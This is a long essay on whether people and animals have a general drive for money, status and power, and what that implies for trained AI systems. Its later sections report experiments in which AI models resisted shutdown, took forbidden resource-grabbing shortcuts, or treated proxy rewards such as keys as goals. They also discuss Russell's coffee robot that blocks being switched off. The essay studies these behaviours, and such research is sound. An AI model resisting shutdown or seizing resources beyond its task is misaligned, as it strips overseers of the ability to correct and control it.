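Most of this dispute is about how people learn, not what they want. Chiappe and MacDonald's general mechanisms serve evolved goals, and a person could have excellent general intelligence even if all her final goals came from hunger, fear and affection. A general desire for control therefore needs a separate argument. One possible argument is that a liking for a particular fruit may stop being useful if the environment changes, while the ability to make things happen remains useful with almost any food or tool. An animal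 that enjoyed affecting its surroundings would learn skills before it knew what they were for.

By Samuelson and Swinkels' reasoning, selection would favour a taste for control only if control were useful and animals would otherwise underrate it in close decisions. Young animals probably would underrate it. A monkey that learns to work a latch today may not benefit until it meets a similar latch next year, and it can hardly plan for that. An experienced adult can foresee more of the benefits, so it has less need for the extra reward. This would explain why play is most common in the young, and it fits White's account of effectance.

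Selection would also have to limit the taste. An animal that enjoyed every effect equally might spend its days knocking stones together, and one that enjoyed controlling other group members might get into fights it could not win. The taste would be safer if it faded as a skill became familiar, or applied mostly to objects and situations that mattered to the animal's ancestors. Selection might then produce several tastes, such as one for handling objects and another for influencing companions, instead of a single motive for control.

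Tooby and colleagues favour a long list of specialised values, but their list includes something close to effectance. They think people must in some sense be born preferring skill to incompetence and understanding to confusion. So even on their view, the mind may have a fairly broad motive for competence. But they list a preference for social approval separately, and their argument doesn't connect enjoying skill with wanting to command other people.

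If control is a drive of the same kind as salt appetite, going without it should make an animal seek it more, and having enough should make the animal stop. Seligman and Maier's dogs became passive instead, but the shocks themselves may have caused that, so a fairer test would avoid pain. Experimenters could give two groups of rats the same food, light and company, let only one group control when these arrived, and then offer both groups a lever that only switched a dim light on and off. A control appetite should make the deprived rats press more at first and then slow down. If the rats with a history of control pressed more, they might have learned to enjoy control because it had so often brought them food.

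## How do people with separate drives come to seek money, status and power?

A rat that learned to enjoy control would want it even without an inborn drive for it. People whose only inborn drives were for things like food, safety and company could come to want money, status and power in similar ways.

People with separate drives might come to seek money, status and power in at least three ways. A person may work out that money will serve several of her goals (planning). Money may become rewarding because it has so often led to other rewards (conditioned reinforcement). Or she may go on wanting money for itself after her original reasons have gone, which the psychologist Gordon Allport called functional autonomy. Natural selection can also make a useful thing rewarding from birth, but people probably haven't used money for long enough for that to have happened.

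### Working out what money is for

Suppose a nurse wants to live near her sister, have a tooth repaired and eat well. She knows that flats, dentists and food all cost money, so she takes an extra shift. She doesn't have to like money or know yet what she will spend it on. But her desire for money depends on her beliefs about what it can buy. If she learns that her employer pays in forged notes, she will stop working for those notes that day, even though she is just as hungry.

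Someone with many drives that money can help satisfy will want money more steadily than she wants any of the things it buys. If she has five such drives, each unsatisfied 30 per cent of the time and independent of the others, at least one will give her a use for money about 83 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). An observer might mistake this for a single strong motive for money.

### Chimpanzees that worked for poker chips

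In the 1930s John Wolfe taught six young chimpanzees at Yale to put white poker chips into a machine that delivered a grape for each one. *Payday for Primates* (1947), a popular account in Natural History, reports that he also gave them brass slugs, which fitted the slot but bought nothing. Within a few days the chimpanzees could tell the two apart, and three females who scrambled for the chips never touched the slugs. The chimpanzees worked for chips as readily as for grapes. One male, Moos, earned 185 chips in ten minutes by lifting an 18-pound handle. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) cite Wolfe's work and later studies as evidence that chimpanzees respond to a token much as they do to the food it buys.

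The chips may have become rewarding in themselves, but a chimpanzee that foresaw the grapes would also have worked for chips. Wolfe later introduced red chips, which could be exchanged for water, and yellow ones, which could be exchanged for a ride home on the experimenter's shoulders. Thirsty animals chose red, but this is weaker evidence of planning than what a female called Bula did, because a chip that had become rewarding through its link with water might also appeal more to a thirsty animal. When Wolfe put a white rat beside Bula, she grabbed a yellow chip, exchanged it for a ride and leapt onto his back. This looks like planning, since nothing suggests that she had used a chip to escape from a rat before.

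Moos's behaviour is harder to explain. When he started with no chips, he usually lifted the handle at least 100 times in ten minutes. When Wolfe gave him 30 chips first, he lifted it 13 times. If he had wanted a fixed number of grapes, the gift should have saved him about 30 lifts, but it saved him nearly 90. He seems to have wanted only a limited number of chips, and rather few once he had some saved.

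The behaviourist B. F. Skinner argued that a token becomes more powerful when it leads to many different rewards. A chip that buys only grapes should lose its appeal when the animal is full, but one that has often led to food, water and company should stay attractive as long as the animal lacks any of them. Skinner thought this explained money. Wolfe's chips were a poor test because each colour bought only one kind of thing.

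Tokens also affect what people do. *Token Reinforcement* (Allen and Kupfer, 2023) describes a programme that Teodoro Ayllon and Nathan Azrin ran for psychiatric patients at Anna State Hospital in Illinois. Patients earned tokens, which they could exchange for goods and privileges, by looking after themselves, working and joining in activities. Most did much more of these things as a result. In a 2023 experiment summarised by Behaviorist Book Club, tokens paired with rewards could motivate people, but less consistently than the rewards themselves. This is a problem for any theory that money attracts people only because it is paired with rewards, since money often seems to attract them more than any particular thing it buys.

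### When a means becomes an end

Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, proposed that a new motive can grow out of an old one and then last without it, as a tree no longer depends on its seed. In his example, a young man goes to sea to earn a living, learns the work and grows used to the life. Later he becomes a rich banker and no longer needs a sailor's wages, yet he longs for the sea more than ever. Allport explained misers who learned thrift in poverty in the same way, as well as businessmen who ruin their health pursuing their plans long after they have become financially secure.

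These examples do not rule out that the behavior serves a motive the person still has. The banker may miss the company of a crew, and the businessman may want his rivals' respect. In each case, an activity that once served one goal may now serve another.

Allport also cited experiments, including several on rats. Some rats repeated a habit they had learned when hungry even after eating their fill. Others kept taking a long path after learning a shorter one, though only for a time. One researcher irritated rats' ears, and a month after the experiment began the rats were still cleaning them unusually often, though no irritation remained. These results show that habits can outlast their causes, but a rat may clean its ears out of habit without wanting to. To show that the cleaning had become an end in itself, the researcher would have needed to find that the rats would learn something new in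 order to do it.

Allport's evidence from factories is more relevant. He reported that workers who sped up for special incentives kept the faster pace after the incentives ended. But in Deci's experiments, described earlier, people lost interest in an activity after being paid for it, so rewarding people for doing something doesn't reliably make them want to do it.

William McDougall, who traced all motives to a few instincts, objected that if means become ends through practice, the most practised skills should be the most attractive, yet people rarely walk or get dressed for the sake of it. Allport replied that a skill is motivating only while it is incomplete. A child learning to walk and a new driver both enjoy the activity for its own sake, but lose this motive once the skill is automatic. Art, science and love last as interests because nobody finishes them. If Allport was right, money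 and power are especially likely to become ends, since a person can nearly always have more of either.

### Is money a tool or a drug?

Money is a good test case because people can't have an inborn drive for it. Lea and Webley (2006), in *Money as tool, money as drug*, point out that money is only about 3,000 years old, and that people from societies without it soon want it when they move to one that uses it. They compare two explanations. On the Tool Theory, people want money only for what it can get them. On the Drug Theory, money also affects motivation directly by imitating something people naturally want, as saccharin imitates sugar by tasting sweet without providing nourishment.

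Lea and Webley accept that money is a tool but argue that this can't explain everything:

- **Coins.** Children tend to overestimate the size of coins compared with similar objects. British adults remembered old coins as larger when researchers used their names from before 1971, when inflation had not yet eroded their value.
- **Money illusion.** People respond partly to sums of money rather than to what the money will buy. For example, a worker might prefer a 5 per cent rise when prices go up by 7 per cent to no rise when prices stay the same, although the first leaves her nearly 2 per cent poorer.
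- **Gifts.** Young British adults thought it wrong to give their mothers money, although a mother could use it to buy exactly what she wanted.
- **Brain activity.** In an experiment by Samuel McClure and others, the offer of an immediate payment activated brain areas associated with immediate reward, even though the payment was a voucher for an online bookshop and the goods would take days to arrive.

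Most of this is weak evidence that people want money for itself. The findings on coins concern perception and memory. Money illusion could be a mistake in using a tool, which people can make without valuing the tool for itself. A planner could also follow the rule about gifts, knowing that his mother might take cash as a sign that he hadn't bothered to choose something. The brain activity is better evidence, as it suggests that money can be rewarding before anyone spends it. Misers are probably the clearest case, but they are rare.

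Lea and Webley suggest that money imitates two natural pleasures, trading and playing with objects. An article in Natural History describes a parallel in Trader, a capuchin monkey who swapped coloured chips for food. After eating plenty of his favourite food, he sometimes handed over chips that bought nothing, or that bought bread he wouldn't eat. He may have enjoyed trading, or he may have been repeating a habit.

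Lea and Webley's two theories don't fully separate the three ways of coming to want money. They count planning as a Tool Theory but both Skinner's and Allport's accounts as Drug Theories, so evidence for a Drug Theory wouldn't show whether money's appeal still depends on what it buys. *Evolutionary psychology and functionally empty metaphors* (2006), a published reply, objects more generally that the distinction is too vague to be of much use in understanding money. Lea and Webley concede that a determined theorist could stretch either metaphor to cover all the facts.

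People's attitudes to money also seem to be mixed. Lea and Webley report that questionnaires about these attitudes always produce between three and eight factors, which commonly include power and prestige, anxiety, and holding on to money. We would expect this if people had different motives for seeking money but, as the example of the three imaginary workers showed, factors alone can't establish that they do.

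### Is status an end in itself?

Unlike money, status is old enough for people to have evolved a drive for it. *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give a person because they think she can help them. It defines power separately, as influence through control over resources or the ability to punish. A supervisor who got his job through his uncle may have power over his staff but no status among them.

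They set four criteria for a fundamental motive:

1. Satisfying it affects people's long-term well-being and health.
2. It leads to a wide range of behaviour aimed at satisfying it.
3. It doesn't derive from another motive.
4. It appears in people of different cultures, ages, sexes and personalities.

They conclude that status meets all four. Across studies of friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, people with higher status were happier, with an average standardised coefficient of 0.45. Louis Tay and Ed Diener surveyed more than 60,000 people in 123 countries and found that those who felt respected tended to have higher well-being. People also work for status and defend it. In one survey of 1,500 office workers, seven in ten said they would give up a pay rise for a better job title.

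Mark Leary and Kennon Sheldon suggest that people want status to be liked. Anderson and colleagues take this objection more seriously than any other, but they answer that status still predicted well-being after researchers controlled for how accepted people felt. People also pursue status in ways that can make them less popular, such as boasting or refusing to ask for help.

This is a good answer to Leary and Sheldon, but it rules out only one other motive. Anderson and colleagues note that high status also brings influence, privileges and better access to scarce resources, so a person with no special wish for respect would still have reasons to seek status. The best evidence against this explanation is an experiment by Bernardo Huberman and others, in which people in five countries gave up money for applause. Applause brings few of these benefits, but most people have heard it alongside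 praise and success since childhood, so they may have learned to like it, as Wolfe's chimpanzees may have learned to like chips.

The first criterion also fails to distinguish needing something from wanting it. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018) found that people who saw their status as high had better psychological health, but that aspiring to high status brought no such benefit. Status may therefore be good for people whether or not they seek it, which would make it more like a psychological need than a motive.

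If the desire for status is a motive, it is unlike thirst, which fades once a person has drunk enough. In an experiment by Steven Blader and Ya-Ru Chen, people who learned that they were highly respected cared more about getting respect in a negotiation than a control group did. Anderson and Hildreth, in *Striving for superiority*, found that people want more respect than others get, not just enough of it. This desire has no obvious point at which it is satisfied.

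A wish for status could also explain some behaviour that looks like power-seeking. Anderson and colleagues think that nearly everyone wants status, whereas some people want power and others avoid it. A politician may seek high office for the respect it brings and have little interest in controlling other people.

### Comparing sleep with supper

*Representations of Value in the Brain* explains that economists expect people to compare unlike rewards on one scale because consistent choices require it. Someone who preferred sleep to food, food to conversation, and conversation to sleep could keep switching between them forever. Giving each option a single number and choosing the highest would prevent this.

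Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher argued in a 2012 review that the brain has such a scale. They pointed to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead whose activity tracks how much people value different kinds of rewards. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, which questions the idea of a common scale, summarises similar findings for money, smells, tastes and attractive faces. In one study, activity in part of this region tracked the rate at which people would trade money for the sight of attractive faces. Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, asked people to choose between a safe option and a lottery presented either visually or aloud. Activity in the front of the region tracked the lottery's value in both cases, and a computer program trained to estimate value from brain activity in the visual trials could also do so in the spoken ones.

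Hayden and Niv (2021) argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that the brain may not represent value at all. Economists work out an option's value from people's choices, so brain activity that rises with value might reflect something else that rises with it, such as attention. Hayden and Niv propose that people and animals may learn directly what to do in a situation, without first scoring each option.

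*The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* defends the common scale, partly on the grounds that the evidence comes from choices, reaction times and computational models as well as brain scans. People can also choose sensibly between combinations they have never met, such as a dull job near the sea and an exciting one in a dangerous city. This is easier to explain if they can score the options than if they have only learned what to do in familiar situations. But this ability doesn't show that a single brain region holds the scores.

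Even if Levy and Glimcher are right about a common scale, it doesn't follow that people have only one motive. Suppose a doctor comes home hungry and tired after a late shift. Supper scores 6 for her and sleep scores 8, so she goes to bed. In the morning, sleep scores 1 and breakfast scores 9. She is hungrier after eight hours of sleep, whereas she should be less hungry if food and sleep both supplied some third thing that she really wanted.

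### What happens when power stops being useful?

Planning, conditioned reinforcement and functional autonomy can all make a person seek power while it is useful, but they predict different behaviour once it stops being useful. For example, a manager might sit on the committee that decides her firm's budgets until the firm gives those decisions to somebody else, after which the committee still meets but no longer decides anything.

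If she wanted the seat only as part of a plan, she should give it up as soon as she understands the change. If the seat had become rewarding through its link with other rewards, she should still enjoy it at first and then gradually lose interest. In a simple model of learning, each pointless meeting might remove a fifth of the remaining appeal, leaving 51 per cent of the original after three meetings and 11 per cent after ten. If the seat had become an end in itself, she should want to keep it for years.

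In practice, the differences are less clear. A planner might keep the seat in case the committee gets its budgets back, so the difference would show only if keeping it had some drawback for her. A conditioned reward may also fade very slowly if it only occasionally led to results, because she would be used to meetings that achieved nothing.

Currencies that lose their value provide some human evidence. Lea and Webley report that people lose interest in them very quickly, as planners would, but rarely lose it completely. Some people keep old or foreign money for no obvious reason. Money may have become an end in itself for them, but they lose almost nothing by keeping a few old coins, and the coins may bring back memories. In countries with high inflation, people have stopped wanting the local currency but still wanted dollars, so most of their interest was evidently in what money could do.

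Token programmes are weaker evidence of the same thing than they first seem. Behaviorist Book Club's *The token economy*, a summary of a 1972 review, says that improvements in behaviour vanish when the tokens stop unless staff plan a gradual withdrawal. But people who stop receiving tokens have no reason to work for them, however much they like them. A better test would keep paying the tokens but stop people exchanging them for goods. Planners, who work for tokens only to spend them, would stop when they heard the news. People for whom the tokens had become rewarding would slow down over days or weeks, and anyone who had come to want tokens for their own sake would carry on.

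There is less evidence about power. Gidseg's participants paid for power over worthless points, and a plan to make money can't explain that choice. But the points had never been worth anything, and the game was too short to show whether the desire for power would have faded. Outside the laboratory, power seldom becomes useless all at once, so it is hard to tell whether people want it for its own sake. A retired minister who still calls her old colleagues every week may love influence for its own sake, but she may also want their help finding her grandson a job.

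## What does the human case suggest about trained AI systems?

It is hard to tell why a retired minister keeps calling her old colleagues, and just as hard to tell why an AI system gathers more resources than its task needs. The question makes sense even if the system feels nothing, because here a system has a goal if something it has learned steers its actions towards a particular outcome in many situations.

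### Is the wish to dominate peculiar to primates?

In 2019 the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that AI systems have no built-in reason to seek dominance. Intelligence helps an animal pursue goals but doesn't supply them. People connect intelligence with dominance, they think, because cleverness helped our primate ancestors gain status and have offspring. Female Asian elephants are also intelligent but live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar argument in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, adapted from a 2018 book. Natural selection is competitive, so it produced human brains that combine reasoning with goals such as beating rivals, but a designed system could reason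 just as well without those goals.

The elephants are reasonable evidence that intelligence doesn't bring a drive for dominance. But the usual argument that AI systems will seek power doesn't assume such a drive. Joe Carlsmith, whose version of the argument Thorstad and Tarsney both discuss, holds that power is useful for achieving goals almost by definition. A system with the wrong goals would therefore have a reason to seek power even if no human had ever wanted it.

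The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this point to LeCun in an online discussion, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a simple simulated world in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee and a person might switch it off. The robot's best plan includes stopping the person from doing so, although nobody has given it a desire for survival or power. LeCun replied that designers would build safeguards into the robot's objective, and that the robot would have no reason to stay on once it had delivered the coffee. He added that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones, and argued that this is why solitary animals such as orangutans don't try to dominate others.

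Money is a counterexample to LeCun's last claim. People can't have an inborn drive for it, yet many work forty hours a week to get it. An orangutan that lives alone also has little to gain from ruling over others, so a good planner in its position wouldn't try to either. LeCun's point about the coffee is stronger. If a system needs to stay on only to finish a task, its reason for staying on ends with the task, whereas a drive for survival would continue. This is less reassuring for a system whose task never ends, such as managing a hospital's supplies.

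### From useful to pursued without limit

Even if power is useful, agents may not seek it, and those that do may not seek much of it. Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help with many final goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Each claim needs its own argument. Most people are glad to be paid, but hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because most find the idea unattractive.

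*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies similar reasoning to survival. Staying on may help a system achieve one of its goals without helping it achieve its goals as a whole. Suppose a system has two goals, to finish a report and to do what its operators ask. If they ask it to stop, staying on serves the first goal but defeats the second, so what it does depends on how much weight each goal has.

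Human restraint is weaker evidence than it looks, because most people never have a realistic chance of great power. Carlsmith observes that few people devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. If a would-be founder has one chance in a million of making that much, her average gain is $1,000 for what may be ten years' work. She may turn this down even if she wants money as much as anyone else does.

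Tarsney reaches a related conclusion from his mathematical model. Many options can't be ranked by power without knowing an agent's final goals, so the claim that agents seek power predicts little about many ordinary choices. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which would put almost any outcome within their reach. The most informative human cases would therefore be people who could have seized a country, but few such people take part in psychological studies.

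### Three ways to hold the same goals

Suppose an AI system that manages a hospital's supplies starts seeking a bigger budget, more influence over the managers and its own continued operation. It might have worked out, while planning how to do its job, that each of these would help. It might have learned a separate disposition to seek each one. Or it might have a single stored goal of power and seek all three as forms of it. The table shows how the system's behaviour should differ between these cases.

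| What the system has | When it should seek the three things | Closest human or animal finding |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Only while they help with its job | People quickly lose interest in currencies that lose their value |
| Several learned dispositions | Separately, in situations like those where each one paid off | Rats avoided a diet that had made them ill, even after they recovered |
| One stored goal of power | Together, even in new situations where they help with nothing else | Players paid for power over worthless points |

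The human evidence suggests that planning plays a large role in why people seek power. People seem to want high positions mainly for the autonomy they expect, and few seem to want influence strongly for its own sake. In Samuelson and Swinkels' model, tastes are useful because animals misjudge what will help them. By that reasoning, the better an AI system plans, the less training would gain by giving it a separate taste for bigger budgets. But planning takes time, so if a bigger budget nearly always helps, a system that seeks one automatically might do better than a system that works out the reasons each time.

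An OpenAI experiment shows how rewarding a system for one thing can teach it to control another. Two teams of agents played hide and seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The researchers rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for finding them. The hiders still learned to build shelters from the blocks, and later to take the ramps before the seekers could use them. The hiders could have learned these behaviours as dispositions towards blocks and ramps, without any goal of controlling things in general.

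Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside argue that a system could come to want power for its own sake if power often accompanied reward. They compare this to people who go on accumulating money with nothing in particular to spend it on. Thorstad describes a similar case in which researchers trained a simple artificial agent to open chests with keys. The agent came to treat collecting keys as a goal, and where there were plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests.

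It is easier to learn to want keys or money than power in general, because keys look much alike and a banknote is the same object whatever it buys. Sources of power such as a budget and a friendly manager have little in common except that both are useful. To learn a single goal of power, a system would have to represent what they share, and its training would have to reward that shared feature rather than budgets and managers separately. The human evidence on money therefore supports Hendrycks and colleagues' worry more strongly for resources such as funds or computing time than for power as a whole.

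Thorstad doubts that a modern language model would repeat the mistake with the keys, since any such model can explain why ignoring the chests is foolish. But knowing that something is only a means doesn't guarantee that a person or a system will treat it as one. A miser, for example, can usually explain what money is for but still hoards it.

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, suggest another way in which power could be an end in itself. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that plans for every environment a computer could simulate and would need far too much computation to build. They interpret part of the mathematics of a learning version of AIXI as a reward for empowerment. Under this interpretation, the agent seeks control even when control brings no immediate gain. The paper is purely theoretical. Its main example is a choice between two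 places that give the same short-term reward, one of which offers more control. An agent that maximised only reward but looked further ahead might well also choose the place with more control.

### How training differs from natural selection

Human motives are a useful guide to the motives of AI systems only if the two arise in similar ways. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that evolution and AI training are very different. Selection changes genes only between generations, and most of what an animal learns dies with it. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second would make about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection makes one slight change to the species. AI developers, by contrast, repeatedly adjust the same network that produces the system's behavior.

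Pope mainly argues against the prediction that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead as human abilities did, but the difference between evolution and training also matters for motives. Natural selection can't correct a rat's choice at each meal, so rats have to rely on evolved tastes that work well on average. Training can correct a network after every batch of examples, which weakens the case for expecting AI systems to have a long list of separate drives like those for salt and protein.

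It doesn't weaken Hendrycks and colleagues' argument, because people learn to want money within a single lifetime. If Pope is right that training is more like a lifetime of learning than like evolution, then research on tokens and misers is a better guide to AI than research on salt. The corrections also stop when training ends. A system with fixed weights that has learned to value something could keep seeking it after it stops being useful, just as people still like sugar where food is plentiful.

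In an essay featured on the LessWrong Curated Podcast (2022), Turner and Pope go further and treat human learning as evidence about how any learning system might acquire values. Genes can't contain a description of a particular daughter, yet most parents come to love theirs. Simple inborn rewards, combined with experience, can evidently produce final goals that the rewards never specified. This could be good or bad news about AI, since a system might come to value the people it works with or its budget. Readers of the essay objected that people may treat each other well partly because they have roughly equal power, which might not be true of people and advanced AI systems.

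Another difference is that language models, unlike rats, learn from human writing before they learn to carry out tasks. That writing includes many descriptions of ambitious politicians and greedy bankers, and it uses the word "power" for armies, votes and money alike. A language model therefore probably has a general concept of power, which removes one obstacle to a single stored goal of gaining power.

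A system can have a concept of power without seeking power, just as a historian can understand tyranny without wishing to be a tyrant. A model may convincingly continue a story about an ambitious general and show no sign of ambition in its next task. Human writing also often condemns people who seize power, and a model can learn that disapproval too. Learning from human writing makes a system more likely to represent power as one thing, but it could make the system either more or less likely to seek power.

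Training tasks may also be more varied than the problems our ancestors faced. Animals have always needed salt, but a system trained on thousands of different tasks will find few particular objects that help with all of them. If it learns to want any means for its own sake, that means will probably be something broad, such as money or computing time. Skinner's view that tokens become more attractive when they lead to many rewards is consistent with this. Thorstad instead expects variety to help, because a system with wide experience is less likely to pick up odd goals such as hoarding keys. Variety could have both effects, weakening an attachment to keys while strengthening one to money.

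However, varied training tasks can teach a system to seek power only if power helps it succeed at those tasks. A system rewarded for solving a mathematics problem gains nothing from a bigger budget, while one that learns by running simulated businesses for months might gain a lot. The content of the training tasks may therefore matter more than their number.

### Do power-seeking behaviours rise together?

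If AI models have a single stored goal of gaining power, those that resist shutdown most should also gather the most resources and seek the most influence. A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that tested whether these behaviours rise together or share an internal representation. The search didn't cover emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. Some of that research may be relevant.

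*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found no public examples of AI systems seeking power because of misaligned goals, and concluded that the case for expecting this was mostly conceptual. The review's closest evidence of several tendencies rising together comes from Ethan Perez and others, who found that larger models, and models with more training on human ratings, more often expressed a desire to seek power and avoid shutdown. But these models also more often told users what they wanted to hear, so a common cause may be much broader than a goal of power, such as a tendency to go along with whatever a question suggests. The results are also more like measures of explicit motives than observations of behaviour, because the models were answering questions about themselves.

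Since then, many researchers have studied resistance to shutdown in isolation. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) notes that some researchers use it as a proxy for power-seeking in general, which assumes that power-seeking behaviours occur together. In one experiment, researchers asked models to shut down partway through a series of mathematics problems, and the models sometimes prevented the shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that the rate of resistance differed between companies' models, and infers that the rate depends on how each company trains its models. Some of the resistance may not reflect a goal of survival, since a later analysis attributed much of it to ambiguous instructions.

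In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) describe that analysis and try to avoid the problem in their own experiment. They gave ten models seven realistic office and computing tasks, each with an approved method and a shortcut, such as taking extra resources or keeping a machine running. They made eight versions of each task and ran every version three times with each model, for a total of 1,680 runs. Models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent.

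The shortcuts were concentrated in a few models and tasks. Two of Google's Gemini models took 57 of the 86 shortcuts, in 17 per cent of their runs, compared with about 2 per cent for the other eight models. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 73. If a single goal of power were responsible, we might expect the shortcuts to be spread more evenly across the tasks, but some shortcuts may have been easier to find or more useful. A better test would be whether the models that took extra resources most often also kept machines running most often. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues have published the records of their runs, so other researchers could check this, although 86 cases are too few for a precise answer.

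Their clearest result is consistent with planning. When the approved method couldn't complete the task, the rate of shortcuts rose by 15.7 percentage points, equivalent to about 33 of the 210 runs in that version. Telling models that success was critical, while leaving the approved method open, had no comparable effect. A planner has little reason to break a rule when it can succeed without doing so, however important success is. But a learned habit of finishing tasks by any available means would produce the same pattern.

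*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used 76 prompts to test 16 successive versions of one language model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, as it was trained. The prompts covered six kinds of behaviour, including avoiding shutdown, copying itself and deceiving people. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer contained reasoning of the relevant kind.

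| Stage of training | Answers with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning which of two answers people prefer | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of training on problems with checkable answers | 46.1% |
| End of that training | 11.8% |

The final version gave fewer such answers than the first, so rewarding a model for correct answers over a long period doesn't always teach it to express these goals. We would expect this if the problems rarely rewarded power, though that doesn't explain the early rise. A larger model in the same family also gave fewer such answers, going from 35.5 per cent at the start to 22.4 per cent at the end.

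The peak, at step 200, is the least reliable figure. When a second AI model judged the same answers, it agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of them. Because the first judge counted 46 per cent of answers as positive, two judges making unrelated judgements could agree on up to 54 per cent by chance. At the end of training the two judges agreed on 88 per cent, partly because few answers were positive by then.

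We also can't tell from the overall rates whether the six behaviours rose and fell together. The sixteen additional positive answers at the peak could have come from all six behaviours or mostly from two. Even if all six rose, a shared cause might be enough to explain it, such as the model becoming more willing to play along with a prompt's story. Alparslan and colleagues stress that such answers don't establish that the model has a corresponding goal.

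Researchers could learn more by changing the model's internal activity. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) applies this approach to a small language model that must choose between staying on and shutting down in invented scenarios. The aim is to make the model accept shutdown more often without changing its answers on other tasks.

A similar experiment could test for a single goal of power if it also measured how the model gathered resources and sought influence. If the model accepted shutdown more readily but gathered as many resources as before, resisting shutdown and gathering resources would probably have separate sources, much as the drives for water and salt depend on separate neurons in the mouse brain. If resistance to shutdown, resource gathering and influence seeking all weakened together, researchers would still have to check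 that the change hadn't simply made the model more obedient. They could test the model where nobody gave it an instruction and gathering resources broke no rule. Obedience alone would give it no reason to gather less there, whereas losing a goal of power would. Telling the model to gather resources would not be enough to distinguish these explanations, because it should follow the instruction in either case.
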